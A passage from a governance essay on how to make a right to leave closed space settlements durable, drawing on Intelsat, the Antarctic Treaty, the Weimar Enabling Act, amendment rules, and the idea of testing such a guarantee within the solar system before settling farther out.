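Intelsat's interim agreements show how temporary terms can help weaker members. They gave Comsat, an American company, 61% of the votes at first, while the permanent agreements that replaced them in 1973 capped any member's votes at 40%. But temporary terms could easily hurt weaker members instead. Forethought warns that whoever is stronger when an agreement ends can demand better terms, and that both sides may race to be stronger as the date approaches. The Americans also needed other countries to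 join a global telephone and television network, whereas communities that own everything nearby may not need anything from the people who want to leave them.

A long series of renewals is also risky in itself. The table shows the chance that the guarantee survives if it comes up for renewal every 20 years and nobody restores it once it lapses.

| Chance of lapsing at each renewal | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
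|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 61% |

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 uses a safer default. After 30 years in force, its main members could call a conference to review it, but it would continue if none of them did. When the time came in 1991, nobody called one. Forethought suggests that the chance of a review may have made the treaty possible, because the countries didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. An exit guarantee could work the same way, with regular reviews and no expiry date. The guarantor's other powers, such as taxation, could still expire unless people renewed them.

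### Amending the rule without closing the exits

A rule that nobody could amend would preserve any mistakes in it along with the right to leave. It might set the minimum share too low, or leave out a kind of person who didn't exist when it was written. But any procedure that lets people correct such mistakes could also let them abolish the right. The Weimar constitution allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority in parliament. In March 1933, with the Communist members under arrest or in hiding, Hitler won that majority for the Enabling Act, which let his cabinet make laws without parliament. The act was due to expire in 1937, but by then parliament consisted of his supporters, and they renewed it.

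The right to leave is especially vulnerable to majority votes because the people who need it are usually a minority. If 40 of a settlement's 4,000 members want to leave, the others could vote 99 to 1 to stop them. A vote of all communities together would be safer, since most voters would have no reason to keep those 40 people in. But closed communities often have many children, and might eventually outnumber everyone else.

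One solution is to make the right easy to extend and very hard to restrict. A simple majority could raise the minimum share or open another city. A restriction might require nine-tenths of the vote in three separate generations, and could take effect only after everyone living under the old rule had been offered a private chance to leave. Germany's constitution has a milder version of this rule. Parliament can change most of it by a two-thirds majority in both chambers, but cannot abolish its basic commitments to human dignity and democracy.

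Somebody would still have to decide which changes were restrictions. For example, a three-month wait between asking to leave and leaving might save an upset nineteen-year-old from a mistake, or give the elders time to threaten her. Forethought suggests that parties to an early deal could agree to cancel it if a chosen future AI model found that they had judged badly. A similar model could also rule on amendments to the exit guarantee, but then whoever trained it could decide whether people were free to leave.

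### Testing the guarantee close to home

Mistakes would be easier to correct if people stayed in the solar system until they had a guarantee that worked. Forethought proposes delaying settlement beyond the solar system, possibly through rules that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Caleb, a philosopher and AI governance researcher, argues in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026) that we should not start any effectively irreversible colonisation until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. A reader of Forethought's nightwatchman essay suggests increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and then repeating the process. It would take about thirteen of these steps to get from today's average energy use to an equal share of the Sun's output. At 20 years each, they would take 260 years, and not many galaxies would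 slip out of reach in that time.

This would allow plenty of time to test the right to leave. The guarantor could send volunteers to live in closed settlements, have them ask to leave, and record how many got out and how long it took. Even Neptune is only about four hours away by radio, so engineers on Earth could learn of a failure the same day and send a correction.

But stopping every early launch would require a powerful enforcer before anyone had finished testing one. People who wanted to found a colony around another star, perhaps to get away from that enforcer, would also have to stay until it let them leave.
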